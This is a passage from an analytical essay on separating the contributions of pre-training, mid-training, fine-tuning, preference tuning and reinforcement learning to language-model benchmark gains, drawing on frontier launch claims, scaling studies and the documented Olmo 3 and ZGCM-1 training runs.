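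Comparisons between companies are even harder. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model ran at a setting called "xhigh" and Anthropic's at its maximum. OpenAI's score covers 122 tasks and Anthropic's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

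The nine missing tasks could affect Fable 5.2's score. If it had scored 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 would be between 46.3% and 53.7%, depending on the other nine. In this example, full marks on those nine would reduce a gap of 5.5 points to 1.8.

**Faulty or contaminated tests.** OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publishing the model's card because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. Contamination is harder to detect from outside, because ruling it out completely would require access to the training data.

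The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar interactive tasks as it goes along. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for the model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with another foundation harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

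The 37-point difference between the two runs did not come from further training. An analyst who compared an older model's score on the Standard harness with GPT-6 Astra's score on the other could easily attribute those points to RL or pre-training. The higher score was also reported more widely. OpenAI's launch announcement gave 99%, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian news report, gave 99.9%, alongside an average of 48% for human testers.

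Both scores are valid, but the lower one is better for comparing models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer might get from OpenAI's complete system. The gap may also depend on training. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to work with its own context-management features, then the model lacks tools it learned to rely on when it runs in the Standard harness, and part of the 37-point gap comes from the interaction between harness and training.

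### What outside measurements can identify

Outsiders can remove some of these confounds by controlling how they run the models, most simply by testing one model with its thinking mode on and off. The weights are the same in both runs, so the difference is the effect of the extra reasoning on that model. This assumes that switching the mode off stops the reasoning, which was not true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison also doesn't show how a model built to answer immediately would have done. RL for long reasoning may leave a model worse at short answers than it would otherwise have been, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of thinking.

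McFadyen and colleagues controlled for longer answers by giving every model the same token budget. OpenAI's results sometimes allow a rough version of this test. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of professional work, while writing 22% fewer tokens. Longer answers can't explain that gain. Better training could, or a larger model that does more computation per token. OpenAI cut the price per token by 20%, which makes a larger model less likely, but a company can lower its price even if its costs haven't fallen.

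A change of tokenizer can also spoil the comparison, and even a clean result leaves open which stage of training produced the gain.

#### Estimating training compute

Analysts who want to separate larger training runs from better methods first need to know how large the runs were. If they knew a model's size and the number of its training tokens, they could use the formula C = 6ND, but OpenAI publishes no parameter count and only a minimum number of tokens. The alternative is to work from the hardware:

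compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If there were exactly 100,000, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ for 30 days at 20%, and 1.9 × 10²⁷, or 15 times the 30-day total, for 180 days at 50%. The calculation doesn't show how to divide the total between pre-training and RL.

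After estimating compute, analysts often label the progress it doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this label is misleading because much of the remainder comes from better data. The remainder also includes any error in the compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that published estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed.

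#### The best score at a given amount of pre-training

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, work around undisclosed training recipes by studying thousands of models at once. They ask how high a score developers can reach by post-training a base model with a given amount of pre-training compute. Most of their evidence comes from a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download, and they tested more than 2,000 additional models themselves.

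They don't use the single highest score, which may be a fluke. Instead they estimate the score that only 2% of models with the same pre-training compute exceed, and fit an S-curve to this boundary:

boundary(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)).

Here z is the base-ten logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, and L is how far it can rise above that level. Together, a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 54% on MATH level 5 and 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

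Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. To see whether the boundary moves over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period beat it. About 2% should do so if nothing has changed, so a share of 10%, for example, would mean that developers have found a way to get more from the same amount of pre-training compute.

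On four of the six tests, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On MATH level 5 the boundary kept rising, and there were smaller signs of movement on IFEval. Base models without post-training already came close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but were far below it on mathematics and instruction following. These results fit the view that later stages of training matter much more for some abilities than for others.

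But the stable results need careful interpretation, because the leaderboard's standard procedure scores those four tests by which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes no reasoning, so the procedure can't measure the main benefit of a reasoning model. On GPQA, the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is only 42%. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with about the same training compute could reach 70% on the Diamond set of GPQA questions when they used enough tokens.

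A rising boundary shows that something other than the amount of pre-training compute has improved. That could be RL, but it could also be mid-training, better pre-training text or distillation from a stronger model. Distillation is a particular problem for this method because the teacher's compute doesn't count towards the student's total. The method also assumes that the leaderboard's models represent what is possible. If one closed developer had a much better recipe, the boundary would not reflect it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

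Using the method with fixed token budgets could narrow the possible explanations. If the boundary rose at equal pre-training compute and equal tokens, larger training runs and longer answers could not fully explain the rise. Separating the remaining causes would still require the training recipes or new training runs.

### What insiders and suppliers say

People who train models know things that outside tests cannot reveal. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three of them: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, which provides a platform for training models. Patel chose guests from relatively open companies because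 they could speak on the record, but this excluded the people who know most about how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their current models.

A Chinese report on the discussion, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, summarises Millidge's explanation of why RL has worked better than many expected. He says people underrate mid-training, in which developers add large amounts of synthetic reasoning data. This stage, he says, already gets a model 80% of the way to the final version produced by RL. In his account, RL refines a model that is already good rather than teaching it to reason from scratch.

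It is unclear whether Millidge's 80% refers to the final score or to the gain. Suppose a model scores 50% before mid-training and 70% after RL. If mid-training brings the model to 80% of its final score, the model scores 56% at that point, and mid-training has supplied only 30% of the gain. If mid-training supplies 80% of the gain, the model scores 66%. The synthetic reasoning data may also have come from models that had been trained with RL. In that case, the figure describes the stage at which the developer adds the ability, but the ability may have originally come from RL.

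Millidge also offers a reason why the last step can achieve so much. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy every token of an example, including many that don't matter, whereas RL gives it only a small signal, whether the answer was right, but nearly all of that signal is relevant. O'Neill adds that a model's success rate on one task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of such tasks looks like steady progress. If he is right, the smooth curves in published charts may mask sudden changes in what a model can do.

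Schulman says that many open models are distilled from Claude and have picked up its writing habits, which supports the point that one company's post-training can improve another company's model. All three men have some commercial interest here, since their companies would benefit if customers believed that good models don't require the largest pre-training runs. Their comments on mechanisms are useful as hypotheses, but their percentages are weaker evidence because they come without experiments that others could check.

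Suppliers see a different part of the process. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, head of product for agents and RL environments at Scale AI, which provides data and training environments to AI developers. Rane said that more than half of his company's training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. His role gives him an obvious reason to emphasise demand for RL environments. But he also told Kantrowitz that there are "fundamental limitations" on how well RL generalises to new situations.

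Kantrowitz takes the shift as a sign that traditional training has hit some limits, but RL's share could have grown without any decline in other work. If Scale AI had 24 RL projects out of 100 and increased them to 80 while keeping its other 76, RL would make up 51% of its projects. The company's projects are also a poor sample of what developers do, because a developer can run most of its pre-training without buying anything from Scale AI.

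A training stage's share of the compute also doesn't show how much of the improvement it produced. R1-Zero improved greatly in mathematics with very little RL compute. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said companies now use more compute for RL than for pre-training. He gave his source as "what people say on Twitter", so this is not inside information. He also said that RL produces relatively little learning for the compute it uses. If so, RL's share of the compute would be larger than its share of the improvement.

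## What documented training runs show about each stage

A few developers publish enough for outsiders to check claims like Millidge's. An open-weight release lets anyone download, run and fine-tune the finished model. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders need the checkpoints to test a model before and after each stage.

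Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good case to study because its paper gives scores after every stage and describes experiments that changed one ingredient at a time (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The paper compares the model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which has open weights but no released base model, so nobody outside Alibaba can measure what its post-training added. Other fully open releases are newer. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major stage up to reinforcement learning (RL), and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one with a separate repository for each post-training stage.

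### What mid-training added to Olmo 3

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage twice and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. A third stage, long-context extension, increased the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

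| Base-model tests (%) | After pre-training | After mid-training | After long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code (average) | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

Each mid-training run used less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training, yet this stage added 21 points in mathematics and 10 in code. It added only about 5 on MMLU. Mid-training raised the mathematics average of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from 23.5% to 59.8%. Other fully open models also improved on these mathematics tests, with Marin 8B rising from 11.2% to 40.5% and Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 7B from 12.7% to 41.7%. This supports Millidge's view that people underrate mid-training, at least for mathematics.

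Better data may not explain the whole gain, because developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training, which can raise scores by itself. Ettinger and colleagues ran short experiments that help separate the two effects. They trained on 5 billion tokens, using only web text in one run and adding synthetic reasoning data in the other. The run with reasoning data scored 26.8% on GSM8K's word problems, compared with 18.4% for the web-only run, and 19.5% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 7.9%. Its MMLU score was 1.5 points lower. The data clearly mattered, improving some abilities and slightly weakening others.

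Some of the useful data resembled post-training data. In a larger experiment, Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and chains of thought from a 100-billion-token mixture while keeping the total token count the same. The mathematics average fell from 48.7% to 43.1%, and every other average fell too. Some of a base model's abilities may therefore come from examples that another developer would save for fine-tuning.

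A change of format can have a larger effect than any of these. When the researchers included the markers that separate chat turns in the data, the model began to produce them in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49% to zero. Most of the drop came from the grader failing to find the answers rather than from a loss of arithmetic ability.

A training stage can lower scores at first and still be necessary for later gains. In the table, the mathematics average fell by 8 points after the long-context stage, but the model's answers during RL later averaged more than 10,000 tokens, which would not have fitted into the original 8,192-token context.

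### Fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL

Ettinger and colleagues then trained a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three more stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.25 million examples, many with chains of thought written by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Preference tuning used pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The final stage was RL on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat.

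Ai2 first stopped the RL run for Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps and released the model. It later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Reasoning-model tests (%) | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
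| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (general replies) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference tuning helped most with programming and general replies, while RL helped most with following instructions. By step 2,300 of RL, the model had lost all 9.5 points that preference tuning had added on AlpacaEval. General knowledge hardly changed in any of these stages.

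Scores in the two tables cannot be compared directly, because the tests use different procedures. On the MATH benchmark, for example, the model scored about 43% after the base-model stages and 95.6% after fine-tuning. But the second test let it write up to 32,768 tokens, so the increase combines the effects of fine-tuning and longer answers.

Most of the increase in answer length probably came before RL. During the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's RL run, average answer length dipped slightly and then rose slowly, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to the long chains of thought the model had already learned to write. Longer answers therefore probably account for less of RL's gains in Olmo 3 than in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose answers grew throughout training.

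### The same stages with a different starting point

Ai2 also trained a version called Instruct, which answers without a separate chain of thought. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning, 23.3% after preference tuning and 57.9% after RL. RL added nearly 35 points, compared with about 7 for the Think model, although both started from the same base model.

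The low starting score is misleading because Ettinger and colleagues began the Instruct model's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which could already score 66.2% when it reasoned at length. Fine-tuning on short, direct answers then made it much worse at competition mathematics. Much of the 35-point gain may therefore come from recovering abilities the model had before, perhaps helped by more working in the visible answer. An analyst would credit RL with most of the model's mathematical ability after seeing only the Instruct scores, but would credit fine-tuning after seeing only the Think scores.

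Ettinger and colleagues also tested the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Think model without relying on a single order. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they tried preference tuning alone, 1,000 steps of RL alone, both, and neither.

| Added after fine-tuning (%) | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Preference tuning | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
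| RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Both | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Averaged across benchmarks, the effects of preference tuning and RL are almost independent, with preference tuning adding 2.6 points without RL and 2.2 with it. On AIME 2025, their gains largely overlap. Either stage alone adds about 5 points, but both together add only 6.6, so whichever comes first accounts for about three-quarters of the combined gain. On IFEval, the gain clearly comes from RL, which raises the score with or without preference tuning, while preference tuning slightly lowers it.

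The researchers trained and evaluated each combination only once. When they tested the same model repeatedly, its score typically varied by about half a point on AIME 2024 and 1.5 points on GPQA. Repeating the training would add further variation, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

The preference-tuning data also came from other models. Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer in each pair, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one. Fine-tuning a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on only the better answers lowered its average score from 70.3% to 64.5%. Training it to prefer those answers over the worse ones raised the average to 72.9%. The model therefore learned from the contrast between the answers even though it could no longer improve by copying the better ones.

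Preference tuning also raised pass@k on AIME at up to 32 attempts, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that it expanded what the model could solve. This is some evidence for new ability, but in Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often overtook their RL-trained versions only after more than 32 attempts. A test with several hundred attempts would be more convincing.

### Fifty-four checkpoints of ZGCM-1

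The Olmo 3 tables show only the end of each stage. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a September report on a fully open 7-billion-parameter model from two Chinese research institutes, gives results for 54 base checkpoints saved between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens into pre-training. All were tested with the same settings and no fine-tuning. The table averages five neighbouring checkpoints at each of four points in the run.

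| Test (%) | Start | About 1.0 trillion tokens | About 2.5 trillion tokens | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic (varied word problems) | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 |

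Scores rose on every test, but some gains came earlier than others. By 2.5 trillion tokens, MMLU had reached 92% of its total gain and HumanEval about 76%. The report describes the returns from broad pre-training as increasingly uneven and gives this as a reason for moving on to mid-training.

Some slowing is normal when scores follow the logarithm of the number of tokens. On a logarithmic axis, the last interval in the table is only about half as long as the one before, so a straight line would give about half the gain. ARC-Challenge gained 6.2 points, close to the expected 6.8. MMLU gained less than expected, 2.6 points instead of 4.3, and HumanEval gained more, 7.1 instead of 4.1. Whether pre-training seems to be running out therefore depends on the test.

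The two sets of word problems show why individual results call for caution. GSM-Symbolic is a variation on GSM8K with changed names and numbers, so scores on the two should move together, but at the end GSM8K scores rose only 2 points while GSM-Symbolic scores rose nearly 15. The developers tested GSM-Symbolic on just 50 questions, so one answer changes a checkpoint's score by 2 points.

### What ZGCM-1's later stages added

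ZGCM-1's mid-training used about 600 billion tokens, 14% as many as its pre-training and a much larger share than in Olmo 3. To measure the effect of mid-training, the developers briefly fine-tuned several checkpoints on the same examples and tested them. The MATH-500 score rose from 35.8% for the checkpoint at the end of pre-training to 74.1% for the one at the end of mid-training, and the IFEval score rose from 29.6% to 72.6%.

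The comparison is not controlled, because the last checkpoint had three passes through the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones had two. The MMLU score rose from 44.2% to 72.6%, but the base model had scored nearly 60% at the end of pre-training without any fine-tuning. Although the tests differ, brief fine-tuning probably made the earlier model less able to use its knowledge on the test. If so, the 28-point rise overstates how much knowledge mid-training added.

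The full fine-tuning stage used 4.9 million examples, some of them distilled from other models. The report's main results are for the model after this stage, before any RL of its own. The model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which had gone through RL. The comparison favours ZGCM-1, which could generate about 258,000 tokens per answer, while the Olmo score matches the one Ettinger and colleagues obtained with a limit of 32,768. Even so, a small model can evidently become very good at competition mathematics without its own RL stage if others have already trained models it can learn from.

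Training on chains of thought also seems to have improved ZGCM-1's direct answers. After the developers added reasoning examples to an earlier checkpoint's fine-tuning data, the model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems without a thinking section, up from 3, but its score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell by 7 points. According to *ZGCM-1*, the two checkpoints may also differ in other ways, including the amount of training.

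The ZGCM models did poorly on long agent tasks. Their best audited results were 2 of 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 2 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal. These results show that a recipe can succeed in mathematics without producing a good software agent. They don't prove that RL is necessary for agent tasks, because only 3.5% of the fine-tuning examples involved agents.

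### How much compute goes to RL

R1-Zero's RL run used less than 4% as much compute as its pre-training. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. Its first RL run lasted about five days, and the extension lasted another 21 days on 224 GPUs. If the first run also used 224 GPUs, RL took about 27,000 GPU-hours at first and 140,000 in total, or 3% and 14% of the pre-training figure. These totals leave out the experiments that led to the final settings. During RL, generating answers took about five times as much compute as learning from them.

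Estimates of post-training's share of compute are much higher for frontier laboratories. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and now directs Trillium Labs, presented one from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in a November 2026 talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, including RL, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

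These are an outside firm's estimates, which Lambert took from a news site. They break down the companies' total compute rather than the cost of one model. As with Scale AI's projects, a change in shares doesn't mean pre-training shrank.

Lambert lists several reasons why RL at frontier labs needs so much compute, including long contexts and language models that grade answers. The tasks are also long. In one day of Microsoft AI's training, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models' chains of thought takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. That monitoring makes training safer but doesn't necessarily make the model more capable.

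The newest open-weight recipes make RL's share harder to define. In a method Lambert describes, developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one final model. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Microsoft AI likewise distilled specialists into MAI-Thinking-1. Testing only the last stage of these recipes would understate RL's contribution because it would leave out any RL used to train the specialists.

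### From open models to frontier models

Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. The rough range calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra is 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 120 to 1,800 times as much. Mid-training could matter less for a base model that has already seen far more mathematics, or it could matter more if the developer has much better synthetic data. The Olmo results aren't enough to tell which is the case, although the larger model, which started from a higher score, gained less in mathematics (21 points, against 36 for the smaller model).

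The borrowed data are a more serious problem for judging how much RL contributes. Olmo 3 learned to reason by copying other developers' models, so RL had less to add. A frontier developer with no stronger model to copy has to get those abilities some other way, and its RL may contribute much more. Olmo 3's costs are also misleading because they exclude training QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Olmo 3 Think's RL data covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, but no long agent tasks. RL seems most likely to add new abilities on long agent tasks, and public training records contain the least information about them.

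Lambert argues that complete frontier post-training is quickly moving out of reach of open research because of the resources it requires. He compares this to the state of pre-training at the start of 2023 and thinks enough funding and commitment could solve the problem. Olmo 3 partly supports his argument. Ettinger and colleagues lacked the resources to test every RL data and method choice, and they reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one to save compute and time.

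Some useful experiments are still affordable. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the 21-day extension would cost about $226,000, and the four-way comparison used a much smaller model. University groups could probably repeat experiments of that kind for mathematics. Repeating them on software tasks that take an hour and a half per attempt would cost far more. Even for Olmo 3, nobody knows where the gains from RL would have levelled off, because Ai2 ran short of compute while the scores were still rising.
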